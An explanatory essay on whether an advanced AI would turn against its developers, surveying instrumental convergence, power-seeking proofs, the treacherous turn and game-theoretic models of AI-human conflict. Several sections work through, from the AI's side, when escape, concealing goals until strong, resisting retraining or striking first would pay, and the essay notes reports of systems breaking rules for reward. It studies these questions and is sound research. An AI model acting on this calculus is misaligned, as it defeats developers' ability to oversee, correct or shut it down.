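# Whether an advanced AI would defect against its developers, and what a developer gains from a misaligned system

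## The question and its terms

Several companies and governments are trying to build AI systems that equal or surpass people at most intellectual work, and many officials, above all in the United States, describe the effort as a race. Each side gives up some safety to build the most capable AI first, which is worthwhile only if the winner can use the system it has built. Since about 2008, a small number of researchers have studied whether the winner could do so, or whether a system capable enough to win the race might also turn on its developers.

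Suppose a state is the first to build an advanced AI. The system plans better than any general staff and writes better software than any firm, and the government intends to use it to neutralise a rival's nuclear forces before the rival has a system of its own. The system passed every test its builders set, but training left it with objectives that nobody in the programme chose. By the time officials give the order, it has copied itself to machines outside their reach. It neither carries out the order nor helps the rival, and goes on gathering money and computing power for its own purposes. Both governments now face a third party stronger than either of them. No state has been in this position, and whether one could be depends on several claims that are easy to confuse.

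### Terms

The developer is the company, state or project that builds an AI system and means to direct it. A system is misaligned when its objectives differ from those the developer meant it to have, even if its own are better. For example, if a dictator commissions a system for surveillance and it ends up pursuing something harmless, it is misaligned. An "objective" here is an outcome that the system's behaviour steers towards, so a misaligned system need not be conscious. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that training can produce strategic behaviour whether or not the system experiences anything.

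Defection means that an AI knowingly acts against its developer's interests in pursuit of its own objectives. It needs no malice. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Instrumental Convergence*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), picture a powerful AI that has no passion for getting rid of people. It has a great many strange aims, and happy, free human beings are not the best means to any of them. (Game theorists use "defect" for a player who abandons cooperation, for instance a state that races while its rival holds back. That is a different matter.)

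Other failures can look much like defection from outside. In an accident, the system makes a mistake that serves none of its objectives, as when a grid controller misreads a sensor and blacks out a city. In misuse, the system does what its user wants and the danger comes from the user, as when a criminal gets help with a cyberattack. A system may also secretly serve one person because an insider trained it to. It then works against the developer much as a defecting system would, but a person chose its objective and benefits from the result. Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe a related danger in *The Manhattan Trap*, a critique of the case for racing. They argue that whoever controlled an overwhelmingly powerful AI, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, making a coup far more likely. This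 danger comes from the winner of the race and assumes that the winner can control the AI.

Accident and defection are the hardest pair to tell apart in practice. Rendall and colleagues cite 2026 incident reports from OpenAI, the evaluation group METR and the UK's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems already break rules knowingly to obtain reward. The engineers who set up a careless reward made a mistake, but a system that represents the rule correctly and breaks it anyway has done something closer to defection, if only on a small scale.

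Loss of control means the developer can no longer meaningfully constrain or correct what the system does. Defection does not necessarily lead to loss of control, since the developer may notice the defection and shut the system down. Loss of control can also happen without defection, for example through a malfunction that spreads faster than anyone can respond.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at most such tasks. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Katzke and Futerman write more narrowly of a decisive military advantage, which requires a leap in capability too sudden for other states to match or interrupt, and a system able to defeat nuclear deterrence. Neither definition requires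 the holder to be a state. A system could also ruin its developer without gaining either advantage.

### How a model gets its dispositions

Most of today's advanced systems are neural networks, very large collections of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Engineers "grow" these systems out of data, as Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion in June 2026, rather than programming their behaviour line by line. In the first stage, pre-training, the network processes an enormous body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the network's numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. Over trillions of words, the network learns grammar and facts, along with the patterns by which people plan, bargain, conceal and take revenge, because human writing is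 full of them. The resulting model can take on many characters, continuing a physician's letter about as well as a swindler's, but has no settled character of its own.

Developers then narrow the model's range of behaviour, mainly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scorer gives the attempt a number, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer may be a human rater, a second model that imitates human raters, or an automatic check such as a set of software tests. As Rendall and colleagues explain, the score is a proxy for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to score well. The score also depends only on what the model does, so a model that reports its mistakes because it values honesty earns the same reward as one that reports them because it expects someone to check, as long as someone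 does check. Many different objectives are therefore consistent with the same record of good behaviour, and they may lead to different behaviour only in situations that training never covered. Testing before release is of limited help, because the most advanced systems can often tell a test from real use and sometimes behave differently when tested.

### The argument in five premises

The worry about the winner of a race breaks down as follows.

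1. Training can produce a capable system with objectives that its developer did not choose.
2. Such a system would turn on the developer when doing so served those objectives.
3. It could succeed.
4. The advantage would then belong to the system.
5. Winning a race is therefore worth less than racers assume, and perhaps less than restraint.

If any of premises 1 to 3 is false, the developer stays in charge. If, for illustration, each had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the developer would lose control of its system one time in eight. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, so we have only opinions. Rendall and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, was at least 50% likely to emerge by 2043. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence the same year and found it hard to be extremely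 confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

Success in premise 3 depends on power, and the usual argument for it is an analogy. Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to control a hostile superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult, or gorillas trying to control humans. The comparison is fair if the gap in ability is that wide. It doesn't apply to a system that is only somewhat better than its overseers, or better at some things and worse at others, and a race might well produce such a system first.

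Premise 4 does not follow automatically from premise 3. A system might escape and wreck its developer's programme while gaining little for itself. It might also make a deal with a rival state. Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, imagined an AI that sends its source code to foreign governments and promises to help them dominate the world. A rival state would then hold part of the advantage, at least for a while.

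Premise 5 contains a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that victory is worth less than it looks to a racer who ignores the risk of losing control of the system. Even a one-in-eight risk makes this true. The strong claim is that victory is worth less than restraint, which depends on how bad it would be to lose to the rival and whether the rival would hold back too. A government that considers a rival's victory as bad as its own destruction could accept the first four premises and still race.

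### Where the argument comes from

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that an AI with harmless goals may still do harm. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would develop "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. His example in a conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot built to play chess. The robot would try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess. It would also break into other machines to copy itself and would take resources, since having more resources makes almost any goal easier to reach. Later writers call this pattern instrumental convergence. It supplies the motive in premise 2. Omohundro's reasoning starts from a system that picks whatever action best serves a goal, and he thought that every architecture would come under pressure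 to become one. He could not have tested in 2008 whether networks trained in the way described above turn out so single-minded.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, narrowed the claim by considering an AI that might defeat humanity but could not count on it. Such an AI has to compare what it expects from cooperating with what it expects from attacking, including what it would lose if the attack failed. Worse odds therefore weaken its motive to attack. Salamon, in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work that she credits mostly to Shulman, describes a young AI, stuck in a box, that works out its odds before deciding whether to attempt escape. Shulman's argument makes premise 2 conditional on what the developer offers and threatens.

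Researchers disagree about how long such a balance would last. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an AI trying to preserve itself might make a mutually useful deal with people while it was weak, and would have reason to hide its goals during that time. The deal would probably last only until the AI could take over. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, expresses the comparison as a formula based on how heavily the system discounts the future, how likely people are to shut it down, and how much it would lose in a confrontation. A far-sighted system can have a strong incentive to remove even a small threat of shutdown. This result assumes a rational, self-interested agent, so it bears on premise 2 but not premise 1.

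In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might obtain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to form a "singleton", a world order with only one agency at the highest level of decision-making. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Together, these claims imply premise 4, that the singleton's values may not be those of any human, no matter who builds the first superintelligence.

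Bostrom's argument concerned humanity at large. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman directed it at states, and in particular at Americans who wanted a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They take no position on how likely loss of control is. They grant the racers' assumption that superintelligence would overwhelm the armed forces of any great power, and point out that it would then overwhelm those of the state that built it. If the assumption holds, loss of control is also more likely, because a decisive advantage requires capabilities to grow very fast, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint provided that the other is restrained. This argument applies only to people who hold the assumption. As Katzke and Futerman acknowledge, a government that wants a broad technological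 lead and expects AI to spread gradually through the economy can accept the whole argument and keep pursuing that lead.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is among those who think that winning matters most. He wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't" have it. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that nobody wins. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, another supplement to their book, they argue that current techniques do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend, so it makes no difference who builds them or how good the builder's intentions are. Their position requires premise 1 to be close to certain for any developer using current methods, which is a far stronger claim than Katzke and Futerman need.

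Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026 for scholars of international relations, discuss loss of control alongside two dangers familiar from earlier arms races: a state may lose the race, and the race may start a war. A state with a decisive advantage could replace international anarchy with a hierarchy that it leads. If the superintelligence escapes control, they write, "it might itself become the hierarch". They do not consider any of this inevitable. They also see little sign so far that China is racing to superintelligence, and they warn that an American dash could provoke the race that Washington intends to win.

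## How an AI could come to have objectives its developer did not choose

Training has already produced systems with objectives that nobody chose, though the clearest cases come from games and simulations. Premise 1 is therefore true in a weak sense. For the argument about races to hold, such objectives must also arise in a system capable enough to matter, and they must conflict with the developer's badly enough that the system would gain by removing the developer as an obstacle.

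### Wrong scores and wrong lessons

Reward misspecification happens when the reward used in training doesn't match what the developer wants. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent was supposed to water tomatoes and was rewarded according to how few dry tomatoes it could see. Putting a bucket over its head earned a good reward with less work than watering, so the agent learned to do that and stopped watering. The learning algorithm worked correctly, but the designers had specified the wrong reward.

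Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the score is right. In another case that Thorstad describes, an agent learned to open chests with keys. Suppose it earns a point for each chest it opens, and keys are scarcer than chests. An agent whose only goal is to open chests will pick up every key it finds. An agent that also has collecting keys as a goal in itself will do the same and earn the same points, so training cannot favour one over the other. In places with plenty of keys, the real agent collected keys and ignored the chests. Training in such places might have prevented this, but a better score would not have.

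Language models present the same ambiguity on a larger scale. A model that writes software and reports its own bugs may be aiming at software that works, at high ratings, or at keeping the developer's trust until it can do something else. All three aims produce the same reports as long as honest reporting serves them, and the reward depends only on the reports. Penalties don't solve this problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a developer who gives a model negative feedback for seeking power. Because seeking power often leads to useful results, which earn reward, the feedback may teach the model to seek power discreetly, or where nobody is watching closely. In the game, a designer could have guessed that the number of keys was worth varying. But a capable model may reveal its aim only when it really could escape its developer's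 control, and no developer can safely create that situation.

None of this shows that the unchosen objective would be far from the intended one. Thorstad imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which is a misalignment its developer could tolerate. A system that would disempower people must be much further from what its developer intended. It must give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering them, or so much weight to something else that this harm doesn't affect what it does. Thorstad finds no known case of misgeneralisation that comes close to this, and many of the known cases involve very simple systems. He expects the errors to become rarer and smaller as systems encounter a wider range of situations in training, much as people's errors do with wider experience.

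Thorstad also doubts that developers will keep stating goals as crudely as the classic examples suppose. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours in order to test drugs. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to suppose that it was superintelligent and had only this aim, then asked whether it would infect everyone. It replied that it would not, because the point was to save lives without causing needless harm. On this view, a model trained on text about nearly everything people do also learns something of how people limit one aim by another, as when most people who want money don't rob banks.

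The exchange is good evidence that GPT-4o can produce the right answer, but much weaker evidence about what a model would pursue if it had laboratories at its disposal. Developers train models to give acceptable answers, and a model could have any of several motives for giving one, just as it could for honestly reporting a mistake. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that even if a superintelligence recognised moral truths, we could not be sure that it would act on them. The systems that broke rules for reward in 2026 understood that they were breaking them. Still, Thorstad has removed one old reason for pessimism, which was that a machine would take its instructions absurdly literally because it could not grasp what people meant.

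### Why different goals may call for the same means

An objective can differ from the developer's without conflicting with it. The usual argument for conflict is instrumental convergence, the pattern behind Omohundro's chess robot. One system might want to calculate as many digits of π as possible, and another to put a company's logo on the face of the moon. Neither goal concerns people, but both give the system the same reasons the robot had to gather resources and stay switched on. Both goals would also fail if the developer retrained the system to want something else, so each system has a reason to resist retraining.

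Carlsmith (2022) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that agents that are intelligent, strategic and capable of suitable kinds of planning have, by default, an incentive to gain and keep power, because power helps them pursue their objectives. If something is wrong with those objectives, the agents end up in an adversarial relationship with people who don't want them to succeed. How strong the incentive is depends on what else the agent cares about.

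### Counting reachable options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to prove a version of the claim. They model the world as a finite set of states with moves between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent acts so as to collect as much reward as it can. The power of a state is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

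POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward that the best course of action would collect from state s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent gets it whatever it does next. E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts, and is close to 1 for a patient agent. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, an agent in a permanent "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average draw, because it can only stay in that one state. An agent that can stay in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

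A slightly simplified version of their main example shows how power affects behaviour. An agent at a junction can shut itself down for good, enter a room on the left where it can settle in one spot, or enter a room on the right where it can settle in either of two. It can't come back, and it is so patient that only the place where it settles matters. There are four possible end points, including shutdown, and four different rewards can be assigned to them in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the best reward in six of these, the left-hand room in six and the right-hand room in twelve, so the agent avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24. If the right-hand room had a thousand spots, shutdown would get the best reward in only about one assignment in a thousand.

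The theorems extend this to much larger worlds. If one region contains a copy of another, then, given certain conditions on how the regions connect, at least as many ways of assigning the rewards favour entering the larger region as favour entering the smaller. This holds for any starting set of rewards. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who is about to meet a ghost on the left can reach thousands of long-run patterns of play by going another way. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own score.

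The proofs assume that the world is finite and fully observable, that the agent acts optimally, and that shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. They also concede that real systems' reward functions are not arbitrary, because designers usually try to specify good ones.

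### What the count leaves out

Thorstad's main objection is that even if most rearrangements of a system's values would make it resist shutdown, they matter only if training could easily have produced them. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Only six of the 24 ways of assigning the four numbers give helping the highest value, but that doesn't make him lucky to be helpful, because nothing in his upbringing shuffled the numbers. Likewise, a system that is content to be shut down acts on the values it has. The model of Turner and colleagues doesn't include training, so it can't show whether training could easily have produced the other arrangements.

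The count also depends on how one describes the world. Thorstad replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. In each state, the agent counts sheep in a different way. If Dreamland has 100 of the 103 states where the agent can settle, the argument that agents avoid shutdown becomes an argument that they tend to enter Dreamland, where they can do no harm. If this result is right, making agents safe is easy. One could object that a clever agent would treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same, but that means giving up the idea that the number of states predicts what an agent will do.

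Even a proof that agents avoid shutdown would not show that they would disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent could want it in order to save the whales. Thorstad separates three claims that writers on the subject often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many agents would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, which he thinks nobody has established.

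Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* focuses on the difference between what is valuable to have and what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with their plans, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take large sacrifices and probably fail. Similarly, a system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its own intelligence or stockpile raw materials, since doing so would delay the milk.

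Gallow supposes that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and works out what it would do if it were rational. In a one-off decision between two acts with different expected consequences, it is equally likely to prefer either. Random desires alone therefore give no reason to expect it to disable its developer rather than carry on with its work. Gallow's result differs from that of Turner and colleagues partly because he considers single choices before sequences, and partly because his agents may care about what they do on the way to an outcome. For example, a system that wants to spend its time calculating π may not want to stop to overthrow its developer.

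Gallow does find some biases when an agent with random desires faces three or more options, or several decisions in a row. The agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its desires, and acts that allow more choices later. The first bias can be modest. In an illustration with three options, the agent has a 38% probability of choosing the one that leaves least to chance and a 29% probability of choosing the one that leaves most. This bias is also not obviously one towards power, because a system that improved its own mind could be less sure what it would do next, so the improvement might leave more to chance.

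The bias towards preserving desires matters most to a developer, since it would lead a system to resist retraining. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes even this bias, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. If they are right, a system could abandon its objective without making a mistake in reasoning, though it could still cling to the objective if training had given it that habit. Sharadin raises a more basic objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*: the argument for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and the accounts philosophers have offered do not support the frightening conclusions.

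### What the defenders can keep

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) accepts much of this criticism but tries to recover what is right in the original idea. He treats power as the range of probabilities an agent can bring about. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and more. If the position widens the range in every direction, as money or computing power might, the agent is virtually certain to choose it, and will run some risk to reach it. Tarsney's agents always maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted value of the outcomes. He admits that this is a substantial assumption and doubts the argument that optimisation must produce such agents.

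Real choices are rarely that clear, because most of them trade one kind of influence for another. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that can't stand one outcome and is happy with the other three should take the first position, which guarantees a good result, because the second would leave a 1/6 chance of the bad one. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. So we can't say which position gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power would predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

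The difficulty disappears as power becomes absolute, because an agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would have no reason to prefer another position. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, unless the agent's prospects are already very good or the attempt would require it to give up a great deal. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may have little predictive value when an agent has many rivals of comparable strength. People who want to win the race because they expect superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage are therefore describing the situation in which the argument for power-seeking is strongest.

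An AI system can gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for, so they all have absolute power over the order at once. One agent's power comes at another's expense when they want different things and won't give way, as would happen between a developer and a seriously misaligned system. An agent might also have an intrinsic aversion to seizing power, but Tarsney says an intrinsic attraction is just as likely if we know nothing about the agent's goals. We do know something about a trained system, however, and Tarsney does not claim that the goals of actual AIs will be anything close to random. He also thinks it is unclear whether alignment will be hard.

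Carlsmith's argument holds up better in this dispute than the counting argument because it starts with planning agents whose objectives have already gone wrong, so it does not need a probability distribution over all possible goals. It still has to show that the objectives would go wrong by enough. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also avoids Gallow's objection without such a distribution, by deriving the direction of the incentive from premises about an agent's persistence. But it concedes that a direction without a magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

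Critics of the counting argument have the stronger case. A count of possible goals is little evidence about any particular system, so the case for misalignment has to rest on how developers actually train. Developers aim at useful and decent behaviour, which supports optimism, but only up to a point. Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests, and they expect the most powerful systems to come from states that want more influence. Developers who train AI for these purposes may deliberately reward the pursuit of power.

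### Objectives that would set a system against its developer

An objective becomes more dangerous the further it extends into the future and the longer extra resources keep helping to achieve it. Gallow's milk-fetching system has a reason to stay switched on, since it can't deliver the milk otherwise, but only until the errand is done, and taking over a data centre would make the milk late. A system whose objective is to compute as many digits of π as possible never finishes. It could use any computer now used for something else, including the developer's, and it will have the same reason to do so next year. A limited task is safer but not completely safe, because a system that gave enough weight to the last fraction of a percent of certainty might gather resources to make sure the milk arrives.

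A long-term, resource-intensive objective need not put a system in conflict with its developer if the objective leaves room for correction. Suppose two systems both work for decades to end cancer. The first aims to end it by means its developer would approve, so it follows new instructions when the developer changes them. The second aims only to end cancer, so new instructions are an obstacle. It could come into conflict with its developer over who decides how to cure cancer, even though they share the goal of ending it.

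A system whose objective is a high score falls somewhere between these cases. If it seeks a high score only on the current task, it may cheat, but it has little use for power once the task is over. If it seeks all the reward it could ever receive, its objective has no end date, and the developer's control over scoring is an obstacle. Both versions could behave identically in training, and Thorstad grants that even current systems are difficult to interpret.

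## When turning against the developer would pay

As Shulman argued, whether premise 2 holds for a given misaligned system depends on how cooperation compares with revolt. A short calculation shows which factors decide the comparison.

### The odds at which defection pays

Suppose we score each outcome by how well it serves the system's objectives. Successful defection scores 1, failed defection scores f, and continued cooperation scores c. If the system gives itself a probability p of succeeding, defection is worth p + (1 − p)f on average. That is more than c when

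p > (c − f) / (1 − f)

If the developer deletes any system it catches, and deletion leaves the system with nothing, then f is 0 and the threshold is c. A system that gets 0.3 from cooperating will defect once it thinks its chance of success is above 30%. If the developer credibly offers it something it wants, such as computing time for a project of its own, c might rise to 0.6, and the system would need a chance above 60%. If it expects the developer to retrain it soon, so that it will achieve almost none of its current objectives, c might be only 0.05, and any chance above 5% would be enough. All three systems could have the same objectives and abilities, and differ only in how their developers treat them.

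A developer could also try to deter defection by making failure worse. Suppose c is 0.3 and a system caught defecting is kept running under closer supervision, an outcome worth 0.2 to it. The threshold is then only 12.5%, and deleting the system instead would raise it back to 30%. Beyond deletion, the developer has little left to take away. If a system expects to be deleted or retrained however it behaves, c equals f, so the threshold is zero and any chance of success justifies an attempt. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for this reason that fines and criminal penalties would not deter an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down.

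The formula assumes a system that compares its options and acts on the result. A trained network might instead break rules out of habit, or be so averse to seizing control that no odds would change its behavior. Also, p is the system's own estimate, so a system that overrates itself will revolt too early and probably fail, while one that underrates itself may keep obeying long after it could have won.

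### Waiting for better odds

A system that is too weak to defect today may be strong enough next year if the developer gives it more computing power, access or trust. Suppose its chance of success is 0.1 now and will be 0.7 later, but the developer may replace it in the meantime. Count success as worth 1 to the system, and failure or replacement as worth 0. If the chance of replacement is 0.5, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, compared with 0.1 for acting now. If the chance of replacement is 0.9, waiting is worth only 0.07, so the system does better to act now. The two options are equal when the chance of replacement is about 0.86.

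Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak, because this earns it trust and freedom, and turns against its developer once it is strong enough to win. Good behaviour while the system is weak is little evidence that it is aligned, since even a misaligned system would be foolish to defect then. More testing of the same kind doesn't help, because a better planner would also be better at waiting.

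The impatient case may be closer to how companies work today. Salib and Goldstein point out that software firms routinely retire old versions, and that an AI company has a strong reason to replace even a moderately misaligned system with one that serves it better. A system that expects to be replaced soon has little time to act, so it might attempt escape even with a nine in ten chance of failure. A failed attempt would warn the developer and provide useful evidence that premise 2 holds for real systems. But if the system expects its successor to inherit its objectives, it loses little by being replaced and can leave the attempt to the successor.

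Replacing systems quickly therefore makes them more likely to rebel, but it may still be safer. In the example, if the developer replaces systems slowly, the system waits, and the developer has a 35% chance of eventually losing control. Fast replacement provokes an immediate attempt with a 10% chance of success. The developer is better off with fast replacement if it can catch failed attempts and learn from them, though few people would consider a 10% risk acceptable.

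### Small appetites and dislike of risk

The appeal of a successful revolt depends on how many resources the system could use. Shulman suggests that if developers cannot make an AI robustly safe, they might still make it less dangerous by giving it demands that people could satisfy with few resources. Suppose the developer offers the system 1% of the resources that a successful revolt would bring. If the system values every unit of resources equally, the offer is worth 1% as much as victory, and the system will revolt if its chance of success is 2%. If the system can use only that 1%, the offer is worth as much as total victory, and the system has no reason to revolt whatever its chance of success.

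Many systems might fall between these extremes, valuing each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Suppose the value of resources to a system rises with their square root. A guaranteed 1% share of everything is then worth 0.1, so the system prefers it to a 5% chance of getting everything, which is worth 0.05. Economists would call this system risk-averse, the kind of preference Salamon's talk was about. A modest but certain offer could keep it cooperative at odds that would lead a less cautious system to defect.

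However, a risk-averse system prefers the less risky course, which may not be obedience. If the developer might retrain it at any time, staying under the developer's control is itself risky, and the system could decide that escape is safer. A system content with 1% could likewise lose that 1% by staying. Developers would also have to train these preferences into the system, so they would be as unsure of the result as they are with any other objective.

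Shulman also suggests that people credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a potentially threatening AI would get from cooperation and what it would get from successful aggression. This would raise the threshold for defecting for any system that wants something people can provide. Making the commitment credible is difficult because the developer can also decide whether to keep it.

### Fear on both sides

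Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game between humans and AIs. Each side either attacks the other or ignores it and pursues its own goals. For an AI, attacking means doing whatever would stop people from pursuing theirs. For humans, it includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely, so a developer's ordinary maintenance could count as an attack. In the table below, the AI's payoff comes first.

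| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans don't attack, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever humans do, and the same is true of humans. Each side ends up with 1,000 when both could have had 3,000, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

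Salib and Goldstein use ownership to explain why the human half of the table holds even though few developers think of themselves as being at war with their products. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than one with an 80% overlap, so the owner will want to replace it. The law treats the AI as property and will back the owner. The company benefits from the replacement, but most of the danger falls on other people, because an AI that fights back may target anyone who might take the company's side.

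The exact payoffs are invented, and Salib and Goldstein say that only their order matters. They also concede that an AI might get less because people start with more resources. Suppose an attack on unprepared humans would bring the AI only 2,000, because people own the machines it runs on. The AI would then prefer peace if humans left it alone. But humans would still do better by attacking, whatever the AI does, so the AI expects an attack and attacks too. A system with no wish to conquer anyone could therefore turn on its developer purely in self-defence. If the developer could convincingly rule out attacking the system, it would remove that motive.

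The game has this structure only if the AI also gets something from fighting. Salib and Goldstein exclude systems that people can reliably control and systems strong enough to defeat humanity while losing little. They focus on the wide range in between, where an AI has some chance of winning and a good deal to lose.

### Why the two sides might fail to settle

Wars destroy things that both sides want, so some way of dividing those things should suit both better than fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon argued that rational states fight anyway mainly because they have private information about their own strength, which they may misrepresent, and because they cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain. In the 2025 paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually severe between people and AIs of roughly human ability.

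Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning a pot of resources worth 1, and fighting would destroy 20% of it. Each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from a war, so both would prefer any split that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6. But if each side privately puts its own chance of winning at 70%, each will insist on at least 0.56, and the two demands add up to more than the pot. When fighting would destroy 20% of the pot, no peaceful split will satisfy both sides if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%.

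Goldstein gives several reasons to expect the two sides to disagree about who would win. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. The two sides may also analyse the same evidence differently. People who think of AI as a docile tool may put their own chance of winning at 100% and see nothing to bargain about. Rendall and colleagues raise the same problem between rival states, since AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. The two sides may also be unable to settle the disagreement by revealing what they know. If a system proved its strength by showing its developer a hole in the company's security, the developer would close the hole.

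Inability to commit can cause a war even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose humans and an AI divide a pot worth 1 each year, and the AI would win a war with a probability of 10% this year and 90% next year. Whoever wins a war this year keeps both years' pots, less the 20% that fighting destroys. Attacking now is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to humans. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 this year. Next year, the AI could demand the 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 it would expect from a war, leaving humans at most 0.28. Their total would be at most 1.28, so they would do better to attack even if the AI gave up everything this year. The AI would promise to take less next year, but nothing would make it keep that promise. If the AI foresees the attack, and striking first improves its odds at all, it should strike first.

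States have acted on this logic. Goldstein's example is Israel, which bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from becoming stronger. He also cites Fearon's later argument that sudden shifts in power are the dangerous ones, because rational rivals may be able to negotiate a gradual shift. Goldstein expects sudden shifts in AI because new abilities can appear abruptly as developers train larger models, and AI systems increasingly help to improve other AI systems. Limiting how fast AI capabilities grow would therefore help to prevent conflict, as well as give engineers more time.

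Some bargains would shift the balance of power between the two sides. An AI that agrees to an off-switch has less to bargain with next time. If people let an AI improve itself a little, it can then demand more. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise in either case, because even a limited concession shifts some power. The off-switch is therefore one of the hardest things for the two sides to agree on, even though developers might regard it as a basic precaution.

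Goldstein also worries that a conflict would be hard to limit. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is at least 50% likely to show restraint too. Human enemies base that confidence on what they have in common. For example, each may spare the other's civilians in the hope of protecting its own. An AI may have no civilians or cities, and its data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein's suggestions include giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, and publishing a list that pairs each human city with a cluster of AI computers.

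All this fits a future rivalry between powers better than a company and a model on its servers. If a developer has a 99% chance of shutting a system down and would lose only 1% of the pot by doing so, the bargaining range is tiny, and the system can expect a share of between about 1% and 2%. Fearon's states also know that they are rivals, whereas a misaligned system may have kept its objectives secret and would reveal them by opening negotiations. While the system is weak, it has little to gain by bargaining and a great deal to lose. By the time it is strong enough to bargain for a good share, the developer may have only a short time left to stop it.

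### Rights and trade

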